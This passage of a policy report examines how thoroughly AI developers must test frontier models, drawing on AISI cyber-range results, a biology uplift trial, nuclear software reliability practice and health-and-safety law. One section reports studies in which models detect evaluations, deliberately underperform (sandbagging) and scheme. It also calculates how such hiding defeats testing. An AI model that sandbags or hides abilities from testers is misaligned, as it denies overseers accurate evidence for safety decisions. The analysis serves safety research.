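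A plateau under one elicitation method is poor evidence of a plateau under another. The HealthBench models gained almost nothing from longer attempts but 14 points from answering again, and nine-tenths of that gain came within three answers. Dividing a fixed number of tokens among several shorter attempts also helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam. AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more computation stops enabling a model to complete new tasks. Developers could use it to decide when to stop adding computation, but they might still need a better scaffold or some fine-tuning.

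A plateau in one model also doesn't predict a plateau in the next. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early, while later ones generally kept improving. AISI says that extra tokens rarely changed its hacking results until about November 2025. Before then, a developer could have defended a low token limit with good evidence, but the same limit would have been too low a few months later. On The Last Ones, an older model levelled off because it was stuck, while the newest levelled off because it had completed most of the attack. A curve can also flatten because a model recognises the test and holds back.

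### Cheap attempts on an expensive test

The Last Ones, one of AISI's practice networks (called cyber ranges), has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that its performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. A tester who made only one attempt would probably have missed the ability.

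The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both ranges, but that improvement may have come from changes to the model rather than better elicitation.

AISI then built Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of $429 and 42.6 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

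Three things helped the models: AISI switched off their safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave them more starting access than AISI intended. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol reflects a better model rather than better testing, so it is not an elicitation gap. The prices are still informative. If the median run was typical, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs cost about $2,000 in total. Every run succeeded, so the first would have been enough to reveal the ability.

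AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with SpecterOps, a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI does not appear to have published the cost. To use invented figures, five full-time specialists who each cost $200,000 a year would alone have cost about $417,000 over that period, roughly 200 times the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs.

A developer may have to pay repeatedly to build harder tests, because once a model passes every part of a test, spending more on that test can't reveal any further ability. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, had expected the Zero Energy test to remain useful for much longer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting software flaws, but only 52% in avoiding detection.

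### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used a real laboratory and harmless materials to test whether a model would help an untrained person make a virus. They randomly gave 77 novices access to AI models and the internet, and 76 the internet alone. The novices worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

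Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The low success rates make the main result hard to interpret. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to succeed. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A 90% chance would have required roughly 900 participants by the usual formula. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on such novices but weak evidence against a moderate one.

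It also measured what novices could get out of the models, which may be well below what the models could do. An attacker with more practice might do better. The researchers gave participants four hours of training in using AI and switched off the models' safety classifiers. Even so, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and many struggled to get correct answers about DNA sequences.

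According to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the trial, it occupied four people for more than a year and cost $1.9 million. That is about $12,400 per participant. *Proof of Time* (2026), a test of how well models judge scientific ideas, cost $11,364 in total to develop, though that figure apparently counts only the charges for using the models. But written tests can be expensive too. METR puts the cost of LAB-Bench, a biology test, at $2.9 million, and that of a virology test at an estimated $0.4 million.

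Developers could share the cost of a trial. According to METR, most of that cost is fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. If five developers divided the $1.9 million equally, each would pay $380,000. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, was one of the trial's funders.

METR says that the trial led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. Whether that was worth $1.9 million depends on which safeguards would change because of the new estimates.

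### What did outsiders find after release?

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, also identified the most severe flaws from the evaluation, so Irregular concluded that the earlier model already had the ability. This shows that a harder test can reveal what an older model could already do, although it does not prove that OpenAI had underestimated GPT-5.5.

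McFadyen and colleagues also found more capability in released models than tests with the usual token limits would have shown. But they used only some of the public tasks, so their scores are not comparable with those that developers published.

A better study would take a developer's own test for a dangerous ability, repeat it on the released model with stronger methods, and compare the two results. No public study appears to have done this. It would be the most useful evidence of how much developers miss. For hacking tests, it should also be cheap if the developer shared the test and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Outsiders without that access may elicit less of the ability than the developer did. *Frontier Lag* examines this problem in academic papers, which often don't report enough about their methods for a reader to tell whether a low score is due to the model or the test.

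### What the developer gives up

Only some of the sacrifices have published prices.

| Sacrifice | Published figures | Apparently unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | About $10 an attempt on short hacking tasks; medians of $168 and $429 on Zero Energy | What developers spend on their own tests |
| Building tests | $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two biology tests; five months for Zero Energy | The price of Zero Energy |
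| Specialist staff | Four people for over a year on the laboratory trial | The cost of a developer's own testing staff |
| Sensitive expertise | None | What it costs to involve weapons and security experts |
| Delay | Eight weeks of laboratory sessions | What a week's delay costs a developer |

METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle to laboratory trials than money. Sensitive expertise may be even harder to obtain. Experts in virology, biosecurity and national security advised on the trial and had to authorise its publication, and a developer cannot buy a government's secret knowledge. Much of this sacrifice is what Asquith called "trouble" rather than money.

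Extra computation need not cause much delay, because a developer can run many attempts at the same time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from 10 to 13 November 2026, before its release later that month. A test like the laboratory trial would cause more delay. METR says developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running.

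Unlike an oil company, which can pump its oil later, an AI developer could fairly claim that a delay loses it sales for good, since a rival may release a better model in the meantime. But it would need to support that claim with figures and show that the test must come before the release.

METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and tightening a model's safeguards if a trial reveals a danger. This would remove most of the delay but add some risk between trials. The approach works only if the developer still controls the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot take them back, so it would have to wait for the trial's result before publishing.

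## What if no amount of testing can show that the hazard is absent?

More testing of an AI model often reveals more abilities, but some questions would take more tests to answer than anyone could practically run. Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and shut down reactors. They could test a program for months without seeing it fail and still not know whether it was safe enough.

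### How much does a clean record prove?

A program doesn't wear out. If it fails on a particular input, it will fail on that input every time until somebody corrects it. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a report for the Health and Safety Commission, explained that engineers still need probabilities because nobody knows which inputs will arrive or which would trigger a fault.

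Suppose a safety system fails with probability *p* each time it has to act, which engineers call a demand. It will pass *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure probability is no higher than *p*, testers need enough clean tests to make that figure 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small *p*, the left-hand side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so *n* must be at least ln 20 / *p*, or about 3/*p*. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. For 99% confidence, *n* must be about 4.6/*p*, or 46,000 tests for the same claim.

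The same formula works for systems that run continuously, with hours in place of demands. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours of running, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, when such targets were normal there for aircraft controls. In their example, a system fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

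Finding and fixing faults during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which programmers had removed six faults from a program, and projected how rare the remaining faults would be. To reach their target, the programmers would have had to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They argued that if a system has run for a time *t* without failing, an observer with no other information should put the chance that it will survive a further time *s* at *t*/(*t* + *s*). After one year without failure, the chance of a second such year is therefore only 50%.

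A clean test record is much more useful when there is other evidence. In 2011, Peter Bishop, Littlewood and others considered an engineer who is 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands. In the worst case, the remaining 1% is the chance that the system always fails, which makes the chance of failure on the next demand about 1 in 100. If the system then passes 1,000 tests, it almost certainly isn't one that usually fails, and the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand falls to about 1.4 in 100,000. Without the engineer's prior confidence, 1,000 clean tests would support a claim of only about 3 failures in 1,000.

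### What engineers did instead

The nuclear regulator ONR limits how reliable a company may claim a computer-based safety system is. Under its *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the company should normally assume that the system will fail on 3 demands in 10. The company can claim a lower rate if it can justify one, but ONR thinks no one can justify a rate below 1 in 10,000 for a single system. If the plant needs more protection than that, the company has to provide it by other means.

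ONR wants two kinds of evidence for the lower figure. The supplier must show that it specified, wrote and tested the software well, and people independent of the supplier must then examine the finished product. ONR highly recommends statistical testing, but the case rests mainly on design and analysis. If the independent examiners find many faults, fixing them is not enough, because the faults cast doubt on how the supplier worked.

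Many industries also use safety integrity levels. A company works out how much a safety function must reduce the risk. That sets the level, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop the software. This gives companies something definite to do, but Littlewood and colleagues pointed out that nobody can say in general how much less reliable software becomes if its developers skip the techniques that a higher level demands.

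A backup system could fail at the same time as the main one. Butler and Finelli considered three programs that vote on each answer. If each fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, a majority will be wrong about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Proving that two programs never fail together would take as much testing as proving that one never fails. So where the most important safety functions need two different systems and one uses a computer, ONR expects the other not to.

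### The protection system at Sizewell B

The primary protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast, uses computers to detect trouble and shut the reactor down. It has four sets of equipment to protect against a broken component, but all four run identical software, so a software fault could defeat them all at once. A secondary system uses hard-wired electronics instead.

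The inspectors judged that the best reliability anyone could claim for such software was 1 failure in 10,000 demands, and only if the company met a demanding set of requirements. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the safety case required only 1 in 1,000 from the computers and 1 in 10,000 from the secondary system. If the two failed independently, both would fail once in 10 million demands. No feasible test of the software alone could have supported that figure.

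The tests used a simulator to feed the equipment realistic signs of trouble. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes plans to run them in the second half of 1992 on a representative set of the equipment. Each test took about five minutes, so tests run one after another would take the following times.

| Claimed failures | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Time | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Time |
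|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 days | 4,600 | 16 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 104 days | 46,000 | 160 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.9 years | 460,000 | 4.4 years |

A claim ten times as strong takes ten times as long to test. The tests also had to include each kind of trouble as often as it would arise in a real reactor, and the testers had to judge every result correctly. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes how independent analysts also examined the code with MALPAS, a tool that checks a program without running it. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records that a minister told Parliament in 1991 that the inspectors would not let the software operate until the company had made an acceptable safety case.

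### Can anyone apply ALARP to software?

Littlewood and colleagues called applying ALARP to software "problematic". A company can price another month of code analysis, but it can't say how much risk the analysis would remove, because it doesn't know how many faults remain or how often they would matter. It may also have to decide on a change before the engineers have designed it.

The same report's answer was that a company can often judge without numbers. If an extra safety feature is cheap and obviously useful, the company should add it. This works well for a feature such as a hard-wired backup, but less well for the tenth round of checking. Checking makes software safer only if it finds a fault that somebody then fixes, or leads the company not to rely on the software, so it raises the same difficulty as testing an AI model.

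In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), a government defence scientist, replied that companies can sometimes measure the risk. Ashmore gives the example of a plant that fails if component C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C fails at a rate of 1 in 100,000 and the backup at 1 in 100. A company that treats the program as practically perfect will spend its money on C. But if the program also fails at a rate of 1 in 100, it and its backup fail together at a rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times as often as C. The company therefore needs only a rough estimate of the program's reliability to decide where to spend.

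Some programs are small enough to test completely. Ashmore's team ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so 32 cores could run about 885 million tests in a day. A program that reads three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no signals has about 134 million possible inputs, so every one could be tested within a day. Such a test leaves no statistical doubt, provided the specification is right and the test equipment behaves like the real equipment. But Ashmore accepts that this won't work for every kind of software.

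Regulators have dealt with the remaining cases by agreement. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008) advised inspectors to settle early which checks a company would carry out, and to change the list only if a new technique could significantly improve safety. The company still has to explain why doing more would not be reasonably practicable. This gives it a stopping point based on expert judgement rather than calculation.

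How much checking is enough is still an open question. In *Nuclear regulations in transition* (Bishop, 2025), a specialist with more than 30 years in the field describes current research on how to balance the supplier's evidence against independent checks. He reports the criticism that people have taken ALARP to an extreme, but says that it is hard to decide what is proportionate and that he has seen regulation work well.

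### Why the formula fails for AI models

In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues advised against using neural networks where safety depended on them, because their behaviour could be unpredictable and hard to validate. Today's leading AI models are neural networks, and they fail to meet most of the conditions the 3/*p* formula requires. In slides for the power company EDF Energy, Kuball (2024) lists several of these conditions: testers must draw demands at random from a realistic model of use, no test may influence another, and testers must detect every failure.

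Suppose testers give a model 30,000 ordinary requests, chosen at random, and it answers all of them harmlessly. They can be 95% confident that it gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 10,000 such requests. If customers send 10 million requests a day, that still allows up to 1,000 harmful answers a day. This calculation is even less useful against an attacker, who searches for a request that produces a harmful answer instead of choosing requests at random. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) warns that users may collectively put far more effort into finding these requests than the evaluators did.

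The formula also assumes that the system stays the same. Engineers who change a reactor's software have to reconsider what the old tests prove, but they decide when to change it. An AI developer has less control, because customers can connect a released model to new tools and write better scaffolds, and anyone who has its weights can train it further. Clean test results with last year's tools may therefore be weak evidence about what the model can do now.

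Finally, an AI model may behave differently in a test than in real use, whereas a reactor protection system responds the same way to a simulated signal as to a real one. By 2025, researchers had found that leading models could often distinguish tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and reports on models released in 2026 describe the same behaviour. In some experiments, models also gave wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, after reading that a high score would lead to restrictions on them. The researchers designed those experiments to provoke sandbagging, so the results show that models can do it but not how often they do it in ordinary tests.

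Even good test results are hard to interpret if a model can tell when it is being tested. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research used a training method to reduce the measured rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Scheming means that a model secretly pursues aims its developer does not want. The drop could reflect a real improvement, but it could also mean that the model had become better at recognising the tests.

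The effect on testing depends on how consistently a model holds back. Suppose a model can break into a network on 2% of its attempts, but recognises the test and deliberately fails nine times out of ten. Its success rate in testing is then 0.2%. A hundred attempts have an 18% chance of revealing the ability, instead of 87%, and testers need about 1,000 attempts to get back to 87%. If the model does this every time, no number of attempts will reveal the ability.

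Suppose a fifth of dangerous models would hide their ability in every test, and the tests catch all the others. For the developer that thinks there is a 5% chance its model is dangerous, a clean result reduces that chance to about 1.04%, and repeating the tests can't reduce it further. In the earlier example, a disproportion factor of 3 required safeguards whenever the chance was above 0.74%, so the developer would have to keep its safeguards however many times it ran the tests.

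### Must a developer run tests that prove nothing?

One could argue that the law never requires useless testing. If another round of tests can't change what the developer does, it removes no risk, so any cost is out of proportion. Likewise, the mine company in *Marshall* did not have to keep tapping a roof when tapping could not reveal its hidden weakness.

The argument is sound, but it covers fewer tests than it seems to. A test that can never rule out an ability may still detect it, which matters if the developer would otherwise release the model without safeguards. To justify skipping the test, the developer would have to show that no likely result would change its decision, not just that a clean result would leave some doubt.

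The developer would also have to consider better tests. A model that holds back when testers simply ask it to do a task may be less able to do so after they train it on correct solutions. Clymer and colleagues consider continued failure after such training strong evidence that the model cannot do the task, at least when it would have to use the methods it was trained on. This evidence may be worth obtaining even when running another thousand ordinary tests is not.

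Even if every further test is useless, the risk remains and the developer still has a duty to reduce it. It must then consider precautions that don't depend on knowing exactly what the model can do, such as restricting the model to customers it has checked, monitoring how they use it, releasing it in stages or not releasing it. Nuclear regulators already reason this way. Under a European standard that ONR quotes, a company that cannot show with high confidence that a computer-based protection system is reliable enough must provide a different means of protection.

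Suppose the tests leave a 1.04% chance that the model is dangerous, and a dangerous model would cause £2,000 million of harm (the figures are invented). The expected harm is then £20.8 million. Starting with a small group of vetted customers would cost £5 million and prevent 40% of the expected harm, or £8.3 million, so the developer must do it even with a disproportion factor of 1. Not releasing the model would prevent all the harm but cost the developer £500 million in lost profit. Even with a factor of 10, the developer would have to give up at most £208 million to remove the whole risk, so it may release the model.

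If the possible harm were £50,000 million, the expected harm would be about £521 million. The developer would then have to withhold the model even with a factor of 1, unless a cheaper precaution removed enough of the risk. Between these cases, a very profitable model could pass the gross disproportion test while leaving the public with a risk that most people would refuse. Nuclear regulators can deal with this by shutting down a plant whose risk is unacceptable. Moving the duty from testing to other precautions is therefore right, but it doesn't guarantee safety unless there is also an upper limit on risk.

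A staged release can also provide evidence, but that evidence supports a small increase in use much better than a large one. Suppose 1,000 customers use a model for a month without causing harm. If the developer then opens it to a million similar customers, the next month will bring 1,000 times as much use. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no other information would put the chance of that month passing without harm at only 1 in 1,001. Developers do have other information, so the true chance may be far better, but the first month alone is poor evidence for such a large step.

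### What an AI safety case can claim

Several researchers have proposed that AI developers write safety cases, as nuclear and offshore companies do. The simplest kind uses an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if someone tried to make it. In the procedure Clymer and colleagues set out, testers think of ways to cause a catastrophe with the model and design easier tasks that anyone following those plans would have to be able to do. They then train the model on those tasks and show that it still fails.

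The weakest step is the claim that testers are about as good as attackers at finding dangerous uses. Clymer and colleagues accept that testers will probably not find the best scaffold for a task. A developer could argue that better scaffolds won't make enough difference to matter, or promise to watch for them and reassess the model. Clymer and colleagues expect that as models improve, developers will rely less on arguing that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. They expect developers to turn first to control arguments, which claim that the restrictions around a capable model prevent it from causing one.

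*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) includes a safety margin in its sketch of an inability argument. The developer allows for a year of improvements in scaffolds and prompts, and for further training that uses more than 10% as much computation as the original training. If improvements exceed the margin, the developer needs a new safety case. This is a sensible response to a system that changes after testing, but the developer has to forecast the improvements, and the margin does not help if the model hid its ability during testing.

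The sketch also shows that such a case must claim far more than tests can prove. In the sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million a year or more. By the 3/*p* formula, a clean record would need to last 30 million years to support the claim that the risk is below that threshold. Buhl and colleagues, who offer the sketch only as an illustration, rely instead on showing that the model has not reached certain dangerous capabilities. The probability would then have to come from expert judgement about those capabilities, because no number of failed attempts could establish it.

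Specialists in conventional safety engineering object to relying so heavily on tests at the end of development. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, and that tests before release are only part of the case for its safety. They want AI developers to show what they did from the start to reduce risk, such as changing the training data to limit what a model learns about weapons. Changing the data is a particularly good precaution where tests are unreliable, because it could reduce the risk even if no test could detect a dangerous ability.

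Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, object that inability arguments treat a model in isolation. A model causes harm only as part of a wider system of software, people and opportunities, so a safety case should cover that system too. This is right for a model that helps doctors in one hospital, but it is harder to apply to a general model that millions of people can use for almost anything, because its developer can't describe every system it will be part of.

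These proposals also differ on when a developer has done enough. Clymer and colleagues would have the developer show that the chance of a catastrophe is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1% over the period of use. ALARP is stricter in one respect, because a developer below the threshold would still have to take any further precaution that was reasonably practicable. Habli and colleagues favour "a proportionate approach to risk reduction" that does not unjustifiably sacrifice other values, such as fairness and people's autonomy. A developer could then object to a precaution on more grounds than British regulators allow, since they do not let a company count the precaution's costs to other people.

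Feakins and colleagues apply ALARP to AI. They note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity of the harm would seem to be infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because a developer could still release the model if reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate. But if the harm counts as infinite, no finite sacrifice can be disproportionate to any chance of it, so the developer could never release the model. ALARP can help only after somebody has assigned a finite value to the catastrophe and estimated the probability that the model has an ability that the tests may be unable to detect.

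## Does any law in force already put such a duty on AI developers?

Britain's 1974 Act may already require some AI developers to test their models, but nobody appears to have enforced it that way. The European Union's AI Act clearly requires testing, to a standard set by the state of the art rather than by cost. California makes the largest developers publish a safety policy and follow it, and New York is due to do the same from January 2027.

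### Section 3: people the business may affect

Section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* protects people outside the workforce who "may be affected" by a business, and it doesn't mention AI or any other technology. Under HSE's policy, for the section to apply there must be an employer or self-employed person, a risk to somebody else's health or safety, and a link between that risk and how the employer conducts its "undertaking" (its business). Whether the employer controls the activity is very important but not always decisive.

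Suppose, as before, that an intruder uses a model to break into a hospital's computers. If the break-in delays treatment, it endangers health, whereas the theft of money or data alone would not. The developer is an employer, so the dispute would be about whether its business exposed patients to that risk. The developer would argue that the intruder created the risk. But Veolia could not escape liability for its agency worker's death by blaming the lorry driver, and section 3 makes no exception for risks that involve a crime.

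Official statements give this argument some support. In June 2025 a minister said that sections 2 and 3 could apply to harassment offences at work, although HSE leaves such cases to a more appropriate regulator if there is one (Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2025)). ProtectUK's *Law and liability* (2020), which is police guidance, warns venues that possible prosecution under health and safety law is one reason to plan against terrorist and criminal acts. A developer controls access to a model it hosts much as a venue controls its doors, because it can monitor customers and cut them off. It loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, but the decision to publish them is its own.

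A company can also face prosecution over a place it doesn't run. In a 2015 judgment (available on BAILII), the Court of Appeal dismissed an appeal by an engineering firm facing criminal proceedings over its designs for pedestrian and vehicle arrangements at Luton Airport, which another company operated. Section 3 therefore probably covers foreseeable misuse of a hosted model that puts lives at risk, but no court appears to have decided the point.

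HSE would be unlikely to bring the first case. It gives section 3 less priority in areas where other regulators have responsibilities, including consumer safety, and in 1975 the Secretary of State wrote that HSE was not responsible for the safety of products sold to the public. These enforcement choices don't remove the duty, and HSE may still investigate if the risk is high or the interests of justice require it. HSE also has less reason than usual to hold back, because Britain has no AI regulator that could act instead.

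Geography is a bigger obstacle. An American company could argue that it conducts its undertaking in California, even if the hospital is in Leeds. Google DeepMind is based in London, so it could hardly argue that about the work it does there.

### Section 6: necessary testing and research

Section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an "article for use at work" to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that it is safe when people at work use it. They must also arrange "such testing and examination as may be necessary" to perform that duty.

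Gross disproportion limits this testing only indirectly. Suppose a company sells software that plans routes for forklift trucks, and a £50,000 test would show whether the routes run through busy walkways (the figures are invented). If the company could fix that fault for £10,000, the test is probably necessary. If the cost of every possible fix would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed, the company does not need the test to make the software as safe as is reasonably practicable.

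Designers and manufacturers must also carry out "any necessary research" aimed at "the discovery and, so far as is reasonably practicable, the elimination or minimisation" of risks. The words "so far as is reasonably practicable" come after "discovery", so on a natural reading they limit the duty to remove or reduce risks but not the duty to look for them. A designer might therefore have to look for a risk even if removing it wouldn't be reasonably practicable. Finding the risk would still be useful, since section 6 also requires the designer to give customers adequate information about using the article safely.

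The wording also affects the burden of proof. The duties to test and research are limited to what is "necessary" rather than what is "practicable", so section 40 probably doesn't shift the burden to the accused. The prosecution would then have to prove that a test the accused didn't run was necessary.

Other parts of section 6 limit the developer's duty. A company need not repeat somebody else's tests if it is reasonable to rely on them, so a firm that builds a product on another company's model could use that company's results. Relying on them would be less reasonable if the firm had trained the model further. The duty also excludes risks that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and covers only matters within the company's control. An importer can't use that last limit to avoid responsibility for what a foreign designer did.

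### Is a model an "article"?

Section 53 defines an article for use at work as "any plant designed for use or operation" by people at work, or a component of such plant. Plant still counts if other people use it too. It includes "any machinery, equipment or appliance".

*UK law on design and supply of products for use at work*, from Northern Ireland's safety regulator HSENI, explains that section 6 applies where no more specific product safety law does, and that powered machinery usually has its own regulations. Section 6 is therefore less likely to apply to a model built into a warehouse robot, even though such a model is easy to classify as a component. It matters most for products such as standalone software, which are the hardest to classify as plant.

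The Act is even harder to apply to a hosted model, because the customer sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back without receiving any equipment. The Act defines "supply" as sale, lease, hire or hire-purchase, which doesn't fit a subscription well and doesn't fit a free download of weights at all. The better argument for a duty is that the developer *designed* equipment that people use at work, because designers have duties whether or not they supply anything.

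The government told the House of Lords in June 2018 that section 6 "applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning software", in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. The Act does not specify particular tests, so the company must develop tests "sufficient to demonstrate that their product is safe".

A minister's answer doesn't bind a court, and this one predates the products now in dispute. The question was about software that controls physical things, designs articles, or runs on "computers under the control of the employer" to support decisions. A chatbot running in the developer's data centre fits none of those descriptions well.

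Little seems to have followed. Carnegie UK (2022), a charitable foundation that had worked on the question, complained that the Act's application to AI had "languished in obscurity". When later asked how it had tested its own AI software under section 6, the Department for Work and Pensions mentioned no tests in the answer recorded by Parallel Parliament.

HSE says in its published approach to AI that the 1974 Act applies whatever the technology. It expects a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, and the assessment should cover cyber security. HSE also oversees AI in the design and supply of workplace machinery, and planned new guidance for 2026/27. None of this deals with how thoroughly the developer of a general model must look for dangerous capabilities.

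Even if a model is an article, section 6 covers only the times when a person at work is setting, using, cleaning or maintaining it. It would cover a nurse who uses a model to calculate a dose, but not a criminal who uses one at home. Section 6 therefore suits tests for accidents, and only section 3 of the Act could plausibly require tests of what an attacker could do.

### A British frontier AI law

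In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models. About 20 months later there was still no bill or consultation, according to Computer Weekly's opinion article *The upcoming King's Speech*. The speech of May 2026 did not mention an AI bill (IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*).

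In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI Bill and a single AI regulator (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026)). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI and that developers give the AI Security Institute access to their models voluntarily. The ten gaps it identified include a lack of safety evidence before release and a lack of independent checks on developers' claims. It suggested that Britain may need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

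The government has preferred to amend a bill already before Parliament. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would explore AI measures through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the government then tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The clause would let the government find what a developer had missed, but it would not require developers to do their own testing.

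Britain now seems unlikely to pass a separate law soon. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has told the BBC a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models.

### Australia's duties on designers and suppliers

Sections 22 to 26 of Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act impose duties like those in section 6 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act on designers, manufacturers, importers, suppliers and installers of plant, substances and structures. A designer must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that plant is without risks to people who use it at a workplace or are exposed to it there. It must also arrange any calculations, analysis, testing or examination necessary to perform that duty. Manufacturers have the same obligation, and importers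 and suppliers must either arrange the tests or make sure that somebody has done them. Section 26, on installers, has no separate testing clause.

These duties have much the same gaps as section 6. A model is clearly not a structure. The Australian definition of plant includes tools as well as machinery and equipment, so software may be slightly more likely to count, but the definition doesn't mention it. Safe Work Australia lists software among the digital technologies used at work, but that doesn't settle whether it is plant. These sections probably don't cover an attacker outside the workplace either. Section 19 is more likely to apply to a developer operating in Australia. Like section 3 in Britain, it protects other people from risks created by a business's work.

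Under Australia's model Act, by contrast, the prosecution must prove that the duty holder failed to do something reasonably practicable. A prosecutor would therefore need evidence of what further testing would have cost and what it would have found, and the developer would hold most of that evidence.

New South Wales has gone further than the model Act, but its new duty concerns the use of AI at work. It was the first Australian state to regulate the safety risks of AI at work specifically, according to Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW work health and safety laws*. *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, a guide from the state regulator, SafeWork NSW, defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". A business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of such systems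 does not put workers' health and safety at risk.

NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) is aimed at businesses such as a delivery company that uses AI to assign shifts. The company would have to consider whether the system leads to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures, excessive surveillance or unlawful discrimination. Union officials with entry permits could require help to inspect the system if they suspected a breach.

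These duties fall on the business that uses the system, not the company that built it, and don't require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities. They cover a developer only as a user, for example if it uses an algorithm to assign work to its own staff. The Act received assent on 18 February 2026, but its main duties can't start until the regulator has published guidelines on inspections. HSF Kramer's *Australia is AI raising the bar on your WHS obligations* still called the changes "impending" in July.

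### The European Union: the state of the art

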